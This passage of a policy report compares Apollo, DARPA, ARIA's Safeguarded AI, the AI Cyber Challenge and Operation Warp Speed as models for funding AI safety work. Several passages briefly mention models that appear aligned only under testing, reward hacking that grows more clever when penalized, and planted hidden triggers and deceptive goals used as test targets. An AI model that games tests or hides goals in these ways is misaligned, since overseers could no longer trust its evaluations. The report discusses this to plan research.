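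Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, still objected. He thought the plan left too little room for extra weight, such as more radiation shielding, and that another route might be more useful to the military. In September he argued about it with Webb and von Braun in front of Kennedy, within earshot of reporters. According to one account, Kennedy eventually told Webb that the decision was Webb's to make because he was running NASA. NASA announced its final choice on November 7, 1962, after more than a million hours of study. Webb admitted to Kennedy that nobody could prove beforehand that the choice was right.

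The argument over routes ended partly because one official had the authority to settle it, and partly because all sides wanted the same landing and engineers could compare the routes by weight, cost and schedule. Alignment researchers have no agreed measures for comparing their approaches, so a program director who forced an early choice might pick the wrong one. Houbolt's experience also suggests that the best idea may not come through official channels.

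### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, a fire broke out in the Apollo 1 command module during a launch rehearsal and killed astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, so materials that burn slowly in air burned very fast. The hatch opened inward, and the crew couldn't pull it open against the rising pressure. The rocket held no fuel, so managers hadn't classed the rehearsal as hazardous.

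NASA and North American, which had built the module, redesigned it with a hatch that opened outward in seconds, fewer flammable materials and better-protected wiring. On the launch pad, NASA replaced the pure oxygen with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. Both organizations changed senior managers, and Congress created an outside panel to advise NASA on safety. No Apollo crew flew until October 1968, almost 21 months after the fire.

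Before the fire, NASA had spent heavily on backup systems for use in flight, but it overlooked the danger of a routine test on the ground. It had also seen signs of trouble at its contractor, North American. Phillips had sent the company a harsh review of its work in December 1965, and the program continued.

The two spare years that Webb had asked for in 1961 helped make the repairs possible. In late 1962 NASA was still aiming for a landing attempt in late 1967. It landed in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline. An AI safety program might not control its real deadline, which could depend on when companies release dangerous systems. It would have to start early to leave time for a setback like this one.

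### Artemis on a flatter budget

Artemis is NASA's current program to return astronauts to the Moon. Dreier dates it from 2017 and puts its average spending at about $6 billion a year after inflation, with little change from year to year for most of that time. He projects a total of about $105 billion by the first landing, planned for 2028, compared with $290 billion for Apollo. (The Apollo figure seems to include Gemini and the robotic probes. The Artemis projection must assume a steep rise in spending or a broader definition of the program, because $6 billion a year from 2017 would reach only about $66 billion.)

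Artemis's schedule has slipped repeatedly. In 2019 the White House wanted a landing by 2024. Astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026, but NASA has since turned Artemis III, once the landing mission, into a docking test in Earth orbit. Space.com's *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027* (2026) reports that the target for that test moved from mid-2027 to late 2027. In October 2026 NASA (2026) still planned to fly it the next year. The agency hadn't yet chosen between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Even if Artemis lands astronauts in 2028, it will have taken 11 years, compared with eight for Apollo.

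The Planetary Society argues that without strong early funding, hard problems stay unsolved, deadlines slip and total costs rise. Artemis fits the claim about deadlines. By 2019 its rocket, the Space Launch System, had received $17.5 billion, compared with $60 billion for the Saturn V at the same point in its development, in 2019 dollars. The claim about total costs is harder to support, since Artemis may reach the Moon for little more than a third of what Apollo spent. Dreier acknowledges that Artemis has advantages Apollo lacked, including a commercial space industry and facilities that NASA built in the 1960s.

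The delays have other possible explanations besides money. In 2020 NASA's inspector general blamed the agency's lax oversight and Boeing's poor performance, according to Mother Jones' *Flying to the Moon Will Cost $50 Billion* (2020). The government also changed the destination for its new rocket and capsule, from asteroids to Mars to the Moon. The new landers are more ambitious than Apollo's because they have to refuel in Earth orbit with extremely cold propellant, which no spacecraft had done when Space.com reported on them. The Planetary Society, as an advocacy group, also has an interest in arguing for larger budgets.

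The comparison with Artemis supports the claim that an ambitious deadline is likely to slip if the early budget doesn't match it. It can't show that early funding was decisive for Apollo, because it covers only two programs and they differ in many other ways. Whether a delay is worth avoiding depends on the goal. A Moon landing will be about as valuable in 2030 as in 2028, so a slower and cheaper program can make sense. But safety research could be worth much less if it arrives two years after the systems it was meant for.

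## DARPA and its program managers as a model for funding AI safety

The US government created DARPA as a permanent agency after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. DARPA reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027. The 2026 budget is about a tenth of Apollo's inflation-adjusted peak and equals 0.013% of current GDP, compared with 0.4% for Apollo and the Manhattan Project in their peak years. At the 2026 rate, DARPA would take about 70 years to spend what Apollo spent in 14.

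The budget has also been steady. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* puts it at $3.59 billion in fiscal year 1996 and $3.50 billion in fiscal year 2021, both in 2021 dollars.

DARPA spreads this money over many small efforts. Its 2016 page *Our Research* lists about 100 program managers and roughly 250 active programs, which last three to five years on average. The agency had about 220 government employees at the time. If the number of programs hasn't changed much, the average one now gets around $17 million a year, or $52 million to $86 million over its life. These estimates are slightly high, because some of the budget pays for staff and overhead. Each manager would oversee about $43 million a year.

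### How a program runs

DARPA's program managers are usually scientists or engineers who join from a university, company or government laboratory and leave after a few years. Tyler McQuade, now the agency's deputy director, was a chemistry professor before he became a program manager in 2013. He later returned to university research and worked in the drug industry before rejoining DARPA in 2025.

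The manager's first job is to propose a program. DARPA can pay for small "seedling" projects to test whether an idea deserves one. The manager then defends the proposal to the agency's leaders, who judge it against a standard set of questions named after George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s. In paraphrase, they are:

- What are you trying to do, in plain language?
- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of their methods?
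- What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
- Who cares, and what difference would success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
- What tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

If the leaders approve, the manager publishes a call for proposals and chooses the outside teams, called performers, that will do the research. Several teams often work on the same problem by different methods. Their contracts set milestones, and the manager visits the teams, compares their results and can move money from weak teams to strong ones. A team that keeps missing its milestones can lose its funding, and so can a whole program. In an ordinary grant system, a panel of reviewers scores proposals, and the winners work with little interference until the grant runs out.

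The method depends on autonomy for program managers, legal flexibility, and customers for the technology. The Congressional Research Service describes a flat organization that trusts its managers to take risks. Congress has given DARPA special hiring powers and lets it sign agreements outside the usual procurement rules, which attracts people and companies that would otherwise avoid the Pentagon. DARPA takes a technology as far as proof of concept, and then "transition partners", often the armed services, pay to turn it into something usable.

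### Evidence that the model works

DARPA's reputation rests on a few famous successes. Its own list includes the internet, automated voice recognition, early investment in mRNA vaccines, and GPS receivers small enough for consumer devices. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) lists GPS itself, although DARPA claims only the receivers. The report also describes failures. In the 1970s the agency paid for research on using telepathy and psychokinesis for spying. It also funded a "mechanical elephant" for transport in the jungles of Vietnam, until a director called it a "damn fool" project and shut it down. Its Total Information Awareness program, which aimed to detect terrorists by searching large collections of personal data, lost its funding after objections in Congress over privacy.

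These examples can't show how often the model works. With 250 programs running at once for three to five years each, DARPA starts between 50 and 80 a year, or well over 1,000 in 25 years. A handful of successes among that many could reflect good management, or just many attempts with plenty of money. The definition of success is also flexible. In ARIA (2026), Kathleen Fisher, who managed programs at DARPA and now runs ARIA, its British counterpart, describes a program that never achieved its goal of synthetic blood but produced another important technology. That program may well have been worth the money, but if unplanned results count as success, very few programs will look like failures.

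Researchers have had more success studying ARPA-E, the Energy Department's version of DARPA, because it keeps records on the applicants it rejected. In a 2020 study, Anna Goldstein, Claudia Doblinger, Erin Baker and Laura Díaz Anadón compared 25 clean-technology startups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 to rejected applicants, companies that had won money from a related government program, and similar startups. The ARPA-E companies later patented at about twice the rate of other clean-technology startups. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but no better than comparable startups in general.

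The sample is small, and ARPA-E may have picked companies that would have patented more anyway. Still, the pattern makes sense for an agency whose parent department isn't a major customer for the technology it funds. The Pentagon can buy what DARPA-funded teams invent, but the Energy Department doesn't buy most of the country's batteries or power plants. ARPA-E's companies have to sell to private buyers, who mostly care about price.

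Goldstein and Michael Kearney also used ARPA-E's internal records to examine the managers' judgment. They found that managers often passed over proposals with higher average review scores in favor of ones on which the reviewers disagreed. These projects did not seem to do worse on early measures such as papers and patents. This somewhat supports giving managers discretion, although early output is weak evidence of whether a project will eventually lead to a breakthrough.

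In 2019, Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney argued that the DARPA model suits research with a practical mission, on early-stage technology, in fields where funders and researchers have trouble finding each other. They describe technologies as following an S-curve, with slow progress, then rapid improvement, then a plateau. An ARPA-style agency is most useful near the bottom of the curve, where companies see too little profit and ordinary grant panels see too much risk. Much of alignment research probably fits that description, but research on general AI capabilities doesn't, because companies are already investing heavily in it.

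Agencies modeled on DARPA have found its name easier to copy than the conditions it works under. Congress created a version for the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, but it never gained comparable independence from the department. The health version, ARPA-H, is doing better on funding. Its *Congressional Justification for Appropriations Committees* (2026) requests $945 million for fiscal year 2027. McQuade advised ARPA-H on how to find and develop program managers, which suggests that the agency did not expect to get good ones just by waiting for applications. In *Changing the Business of Breakthroughs*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Regina Dugan and Kaigham Gabriel, who both helped lead DARPA, argue that its model can work for problems outside defense, but that this would take new approaches that cross national borders and scientific fields.

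### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

The closest thing to a DARPA program for AI safety is Safeguarded AI, run by the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which was itself modeled on DARPA. Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million (about $79 million), roughly the lifetime budget of a single DARPA program. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), program directors usually serve three years and can get two more. ARIA says the limit forces them to cut projects that aren't working.

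The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad. His idea, as ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes it, was to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits. For an AI system running an electricity grid, it would work roughly like this:

1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid.
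2. They write a specification of acceptable behavior, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout.
3. An AI system proposes a way to run the grid, together with a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof. If the proof fails, the AI system doesn't get to act.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found the solution. But the proof is only as good as the model and the specification. If the model leaves out a way for the grid to fail, the proof doesn't cover it.

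ARIA split the work into three technical areas: the language and tools for writing models and checking proofs, the machine learning needed to use them, and applications. In *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), ARIA planned to give the machine-learning money to a single large research organization.

ARIA never made that award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop, and the chief executive agreed that they should. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

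Soon afterwards ARIA also canceled a planned funding call for applications in physical systems such as energy grids, and moved that part of the program toward cybersecurity. By the end of April 2026 Dalrymple had become an adviser and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, was its director. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android phones. In September ARIA opened another call, with quarterly deadlines, for a small number of additional projects.

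As an example of program management, this is impressive. Dalrymple published the first version of his thesis in February 2024, and by November 2025 he had abandoned a third of its structure because the facts had changed. A grant committee would have found it hard to move so fast, and an agency that had already signed a five-year contract would have found it harder still. (The late cancellation presumably wasted a good deal of the applicants' time.)

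The change in goals is less encouraging. The program originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the program now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA could fund the technology, but it couldn't make frontier AI companies or governments adopt it. In this report's terms, the program began close to alignment research and is now mostly an AI security program.

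Security was the easier fit because DARPA had already shown that the basic method could work in HACMS, a program Fisher had managed. Its research teams used mathematical proofs to build software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carries a crew. The main obstacle was the labor of writing the proofs, which AI might reduce. But the new program still depends on progress in alignment elsewhere. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", because how useful AI is for writing proofs depends partly on how reliable the models are.

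ARIA's freedom from "red tape", which its founders intended, has also brought criticism. In *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, an investigation with the Guardian, Amin and Wichers questioned awards across the agency. In one case, ARIA gave £10.9 million to the US venture capital firm Pillar VC for research fellowships a day after the firm set up a British subsidiary. ARIA replied that more than 80% of its money goes to teams in the UK and that its contracts with foreign organizations protect British interests. A public AI safety program would face the same complaint more often, since most leading AI companies are American.

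### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, funded much of the work with prizes instead of research contracts. Teams built AI systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software used by banks, hospitals and utilities. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second, explains that the rules banned human help while the systems were running. Teams scored points for finding a flaw, proving it was real and fixing it, with credit for speed and accuracy.

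Seven teams advanced from the semifinal in August 2024 and won $2 million each, according to DARPA (2024). The top three in the final a year later won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, took first place. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credits for their models.

To measure performance, the organizers planted 63 flaws in real software. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the overall results, and CyberScoop breaks down the repairs to the real flaws by programming language:

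| Type of flaw | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Planted (63 in total) | 54 | 43 |
| Real, in software written in C | 6 | 0 |
| Real, in software written in Java | 12 | 11 |

The systems found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% in the semifinal, and repaired 68% of them, up from 25%. (Early reports gave 77% and 61% because DARPA first thought it had planted 70 flaws.) They did about equally well in C and Java on planted flaws, but on real flaws they repaired almost everything in Java and none of the six in C. Six flaws are too few to prove much, but the difference suggests that success on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones.

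DARPA also advertised a cost of about $152 per task, far below what companies often pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. According to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, DARPA got this figure by dividing the $359,000 that teams spent on computing and AI models in the final by the number of successful submissions. These included proofs, repairs and assessments of bug reports, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw. Dividing by the 72 distinct flaws found gives about $5,000 each. Both figures cover only the cost of running the finished systems, and leave out two years of salaries and at least $22.5 million in prizes that went into developing them.

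The obvious customers for the challenge's systems were the people who maintain important software. Four teams released their systems as open source on the day of the results, and DARPA said the other three would follow within weeks. It also set aside $1.4 million in extra prizes for putting the technology to use. According to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*, teams could collect this money only by showing they had deployed their systems in critical infrastructure projects. This condition was sensible because published code may go unused. The August 2025 results show what the systems could do in a competition, and adoption would have to come later. *SoK* (2026), a technical analysis of the competition, credits the teams with real advances but identifies limitations that researchers still need to solve.

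Meanwhile, general AI models were improving quickly. In April 2026, eight months after the final, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. As with Safeguarded AI, commercial progress threatened to overtake a specialized program. A two-year competition limits the damage, and its tests and data can remain useful after newer models replace the winning systems.

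### The AI Action Plan's research call

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a DARPA program much closer to alignment, in collaboration with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. The program would cover interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model; AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it misbehaves; and adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail.

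DARPA has already funded research on parts of this agenda. Its Explainable AI program, which began in 2017, funded methods for making AI systems' decisions easier to understand, and a later program, GARD, funded defenses against deceptive inputs. Both began before today's general-purpose models dominated the field.

The Action Plan made recommendations but provided no money. DARPA's request for fiscal year 2027 is $717 million above its 2026 budget, but these totals don't show whether any of the increase is for the recommended program, or whether DARPA has started it. An average DARPA program costs about $17 million a year, which is more than the entire budget of CAISI, one of the recommended program's partners. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts that budget at about $10 million this year.

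### Whether the model fits alignment

Heilmeier's question about midway and final tests is probably the hardest one for an alignment program manager to answer. Engineers can measure whether a rocket engine produces enough thrust, but researchers can't yet measure directly whether a model has the goals its developers intended. A capable model might behave well only because it recognizes a test, so any milestone based on good behavior would reward teams for making models appear aligned.

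The AI Cyber Challenge suggests a partial solution. Organizers could train models with hidden faults, such as a secret goal or a tendency to deceive users in certain situations, and ask teams to find them without being told what to look for. Because the manager would know the right answers, they could fairly compare interpretability and other ways of checking models. The competition's results on real flaws in C show the limitation of this approach, which is that planted faults may be easier to find or fix than ones that develop during training. The manager would need to change the tests often and treat a high score as evidence about a method rather than proof that a model is safe.

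Some alignment research, including theoretical work on what it means for a system to have goals, has no good tests yet. DARPA-style milestones could push researchers away from this work and toward whatever is easiest to measure. Ordinary grants are a better way to fund it. UK AISI already funds alignment research through grants, with ARIA among the backers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

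Frontier AI companies are the obvious customers for alignment research because they train the models. They have reasons to adopt methods that make their products more reliable, but fewer reasons to adopt ones that delay a release or make a model less useful. They may also use the results to build more capable systems. Dalrymple expects companies to train models on his program's proof-checking tools, and he thinks this would benefit both sides because better models would make the tools more valuable. People who think AI is already advancing too quickly would see this as a drawback.

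A government could create other customers. The Pentagon could require certain tests before it buys an AI system, and CAISI or UK AISI could use new methods in their evaluations. Without such a buyer or regulator, an alignment program could meet every milestone without changing how companies train their models. This is less of a problem for AI security, because data center owners, software maintainers and governments already want protection from attacks.

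Pay matters less for this model than for a large government laboratory, because DARPA needs few managers. At its ratio of two and a half programs per manager, 20 alignment programs would need eight managers. UK AISI's experience also suggests that a government body can recruit technical staff. It has about 100 employees, some of them from tech companies, and the head of one of its red teams chose the job over one in San Francisco.

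But those few managers need to understand frontier models well enough to reject a fashionable idea, and leading researchers have to trust their judgment. Many people with that expertise work at AI companies and own shares in them. Federal ethics law generally bars officials from decisions that affect their own finances, so a new manager might have to sell their shares, which can be difficult if the company is private, or stay out of decisions about a company the program is likely to fund. Universities can lend staff to federal agencies under a program that lets the staff keep their usual salaries, but it doesn't cover employees of for-profit companies. A government would probably find it easier to recruit from universities and nonprofit groups, whose researchers may have less experience with the most advanced models.

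## Operation Warp Speed: a crash program run through private firms

In 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, a crash program run mainly by placing orders with drug companies. It paid six vaccine developers to test COVID-19 vaccines, make them in bulk, or both. The developers already had the technology, as frontier AI companies do now, so the program is the closest recent precedent for a mission that has to work through private firms. People have borrowed its name for AI, though not necessarily for AI safety. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) opens with forecasts that artificial general intelligence will arrive before the end of the decade.

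### Cost and timeline

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense launched Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020. They wanted 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. HHS had begun paying for vaccine development in March, and it brought in its scientific agencies, including the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Defense signed the large production contracts on HHS's behalf. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had managed construction for the Manhattan Project, oversaw projects to expand vaccine factories.

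The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine for emergency use 210 days after the launch, on December 11, and Moderna's a week later. Both were about 95% effective in trials. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, nobody had ever developed a vaccine faster.

The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. A second audit, GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), put the figure at $20 billion or more by March 14, 2021. That is about $25 billion in 2025 dollars, using consumer prices. The total is somewhat less than the Manhattan Project cost, but it was committed in about one year instead of five. The $20 billion was roughly 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the share that Manhattan and Apollo each reached at their peaks.

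Most of the money went to buying vaccines rather than to research. A study described by the Petrie-Flom Center (2023) at Harvard Law School counted $31.6 billion of US spending on messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines between the start of the pandemic and March 2022. Clinical trials and development accounted for about 8%, or $2.5 billion, and purchases for nearly all the rest.

### Six vaccines and three technologies

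In 2020 nobody knew which vaccine would work, so the government backed six, based on three technologies. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that make the body's cells produce a piece of the virus. A viral vector vaccine delivers similar instructions inside a different, harmless virus. A protein vaccine contains the piece of virus itself, plus an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

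| Company | Technology | First production award | Status in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorized December 11 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Authorized December 18 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $1.0 billion | Authorized February 27 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | First results from final trials |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Final trial results from Britain only |
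| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Delayed, still in mid-stage trials |

Each award was for 100 million doses. More than half the money in these first awards went to companies that still had no vaccine authorized in the United States the following March.

Spreading the money across six vaccines and three technologies was still sensible, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each vaccine had a 30% chance of success. If the six outcomes were independent, the probability that at least one vaccine would work was 88%. If the two vaccines based on each technology always succeeded or failed together, the government had in effect three chances, and the probability fell to 66%. If all six had used the same technology and shared the same fate, it would have been 30%.

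The companies also saved time by overlapping steps they would normally take in sequence. They started large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running, much as the Manhattan Project built plants for unproven processes. If a trial had failed, the doses would have been useless. Some companies ran animal studies alongside human trials. But GAO found that every company checked safety and immune response in a small group before starting large trials.

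To get scarce supplies, the government used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets federal agencies put their orders ahead of other customers'. By December 2020 it had given priority ratings to 18 supply contracts. Staff at one vaccine factory said they were waiting four to 12 weeks for items that, before the pandemic, usually shipped within a week. Officials also arranged visas for foreign technicians and asked for 16 military staff to fill quality-control jobs at two factories.

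In 2021, officials told GAO that the priority ratings for COVID-19 vaccines were beginning to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine, although HHS blamed the delays mainly on worldwide demand. If a government claimed priority on chips for AI safety research, other buyers would also have to wait longer.

### The Moderna and Pfizer contracts

Moderna took public money to develop its vaccine. Pfizer took only a purchase order. GAO describes the terms of both deals:

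| | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| Development money | $430 million in April 2020 | None |
| Price of the first 100 million doses | $12.25 each, plus $3 each for authorization by January 31, 2021 | $19.50 each |
| When the government paid | As Moderna met milestones, even before authorization | On delivery, after authorization |
| Government staff in the factories | Yes | No |
| Right to have another firm make the vaccine if the company stopped | Yes | No |

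The government carried much of the cost of failure, while Moderna's profits still depended on success. If Moderna's vaccine had failed its final trial, the Pentagon could have canceled the production contract, but the government would already have paid much of that money, along with the $430 million for development. Moderna would have lost the remaining payments, the $300 million bonus, and the chance to sell another 400 million doses that the government had an option to buy at $16.50 each.

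Pfizer carried the scientific and manufacturing risk. If it had dropped its vaccine because of poor trial results, the US government would have owed it nothing. The US government took the smaller risk of having to pay for 100 million doses after a better vaccine had appeared. Pfizer's partner BioNTech received money from the German government, so the vaccine wasn't a purely private project.

Moderna's price looks lower than Pfizer's partly because it excludes federal research funding. *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts*, a comparison of nine countries, puts that funding at nearly $1 billion. Adding it to the price of the first 300 million doses, including the bonus, gives about $19 a dose, almost the same as Pfizer's. But Moderna's deal gave the government more information and control than Pfizer's did.

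Pfizer finished first without development money, but it was a large company that could afford to wait for payment. Officials said milestone payments helped Moderna with its cash flow. The largest AI companies could probably wait for payment too, but many small security firms would need milestone payments like Moderna's.

### The research that came first

Scientists designed a vaccine candidate within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, as Jeff Coller recalls in *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*. They could do this because much of the science already existed. CIDRAP's *35 years of US investment in research led to development of mRNA*, an article from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, lists the main advances that US public money had supported:

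- ways to make and modify mRNA
- tiny fat particles that carry it into cells
- knowledge of the structure of the spike protein, the part of a coronavirus that most COVID-19 vaccines target
- the basic methods for turning mRNA into a vaccine

From 1985 to 2019 the government spent at least $337 million on research that led directly to the mRNA vaccines, an average of less than $10 million a year. The total was about 1% of what it later spent on the vaccines. DARPA contributed too, with a 2013 grant to Moderna worth up to $24.6 million. These figures leave out private investment and most of the wider biology research the work relied on.

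Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that didn't manage to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly, and concluded that BioNTech and Moderna benefited from years of work on the technology, including clinical trials for other diseases. Operation Warp Speed sped up the last stage of a long research effort, so as a model for alignment it has the same limit as OSRD.

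### Distribution and prices

The program was much better at producing vaccines than at delivering them to patients. By mid-January 2021, 31 million doses had arrived but health workers had given only 12 million. State and local officials told GAO that they often didn't know how many doses they would get or when. In September 2020, GAO had urged HHS to set a date for a national distribution plan. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), Congress provided $8.75 billion for vaccine distribution and related work only in late December, after vaccinations had begun.

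Production was also behind schedule. By the end of January, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna had promised for the end of March. The rollout then improved, and by March 27 health workers had given 148 million of the 181 million doses delivered. In an AI security program, the equivalent of distribution would be getting AI companies and data centers to install what the government had bought. That would need its own budget and plan from the start.

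The contracts also gave the government little control over later prices. The Pentagon had negotiated the right to bring in another manufacturer if a company stopped making its vaccine, but not if the company sharply raised its price. Officials thought competition would make a large increase unlikely. Yet by January 2023 Moderna had announced plans to raise its price by nearly 400% (Ramachandran 2023, *If Left Unchecked*). An AI safety program should settle prices and rights before it pays, because companies have less reason to agree afterwards.

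Even so, the vaccines were worth far more than they cost. Health Policy Watch's *U.S. Government Invested $31.9 Billion in mRNA Vaccine Research and Procurement* cites an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 1.1 million US deaths in their first year. The $31.6 billion works out to less than $30,000 per death prevented, not counting the cost of giving the shots. Some of those lives would have been saved without the program, because Pfizer was developing its vaccine with its own money.

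### Buying AI security in advance

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, if someone makes it and it passes an agreed test. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, calls this kind of payment "pull funding", while "push funding" pays for work up front. He thinks pull funding is most useful when the funder can't predict who will succeed but can easily check whether someone has.

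Some AI security products fit this description. Delaney's main example is a device that would let a data center run existing AI models but not train new ones. A government could promise to buy several thousand from any company whose design met limits on cost and slowdown and withstood attack by independent testers. He also suggests prizes for cybersecurity and for ways to prove what a data center's computers are doing without revealing private data. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US government speed up work on similar verification technologies, so that rivals who distrust each other can check that both are keeping an agreement.

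Better protection for model weights is another candidate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property but will still spend less on security than is best for society. One likely reason is that other people would suffer much of the damage if criminals or a hostile government stole a dangerous model. A public buyer could pay for the extra protection.

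The test would be harder to design. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, suggests paying for a cheap measure that reduces the risk of theft by a set percentage, as judged by independent forecasters. But forecasts about rare events are hard to check, and the losers would have good reason to dispute them. The essay describes an XPRIZE competition that ended without a grand prize because teams that had passed the objective tests failed a subjective one. Paying skilled attackers to try to steal the weights would give a clearer result, although a failed attack shows only that those attackers failed in the time they had. The buyer could hold back part of the price until the system had survived a year or two of real use.

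Some security work needs funding before anything can be tested. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* points out that highly secure computing facilities take a long time to set up. A government could start building them before it knew exactly which models they would hold, as Operation Warp Speed did with vaccine factories. The risk would be lower than it was for the factories, because a secure data center would have other uses.

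### Why alignment has no equivalent of a vaccine trial

In a vaccine trial, researchers give some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, and then count how many in each group fall ill:

> efficacy = 1 − (rate of illness with the vaccine ÷ rate of illness with the placebo)

Moderna's final trial had 30,420 participants and found the vaccine 94.1% effective, meaning that vaccinated participants fell ill about 6% as often as those given a placebo. Pfizer's contract could depend on this kind of evidence because the researchers had a clear outcome to count, the placebo group showed what would have happened without the vaccine, and the FDA could make an independent decision that both sides accepted.

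Alignment has no such outcome to count, because researchers can't yet measure a model's goals directly. It also has no accepted authority whose approval could trigger payment. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, contrasts AI with new weapons, which must pass strict procurement standards and independent testing before the military uses them.

Paying companies for good test results, like paying them for DARPA-style milestones, could reward them for making their models appear aligned. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that current training methods produce models that seek high scores, and that penalizing these models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

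A passing result might not last either. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK government's AI Security Institute warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Vaccines had a milder version of this problem. By early 2021 the FDA was checking whether they worked against new variants, but it could use established methods, which alignment researchers don't yet have.

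Delaney is pessimistic about writing a detailed technical specification for a solution to alignment. He considers a prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, that a panel of researchers would award once they agreed someone had solved the problem, but he doubts that a single final prize suits a field where progress will probably come in many steps. He sees more promise in AI control, where a funder could pay for a monitoring system that catches a deliberately misaligned model often enough without using too much computing power. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have already run a small, related contest, offering $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger they had planted in a model.

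A reader of the LessWrong essay also objected that AI systems may already be able to work on the few alignment problems that have reliable measures. If so, a large prize would add little. The author replied that AI is weakest where the goal is clear but the method isn't, and that prizes suit those problems. This reply will become less convincing as AI systems get better at research, and it doesn't cover problems whose goal nobody can yet define.

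For now, governments mostly pay for alignment research as it is done. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* from the AI Security Institute, researchers are paid monthly, after they submit reports on their milestones. This resembles Moderna's milestone payments, but there is no final trial to show whether the product works.

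## What frontier AI companies spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, put $410 billion into capital expenditure in 2025. After their first-quarter results they planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77%, according to investingLive's *AI infrastructure spending is the largest non war project in human history* (2026). Their guidance after third-quarter earnings, in late October, adds up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, lists each company's forecast:

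| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect a large increase in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend $1 trillion that year.

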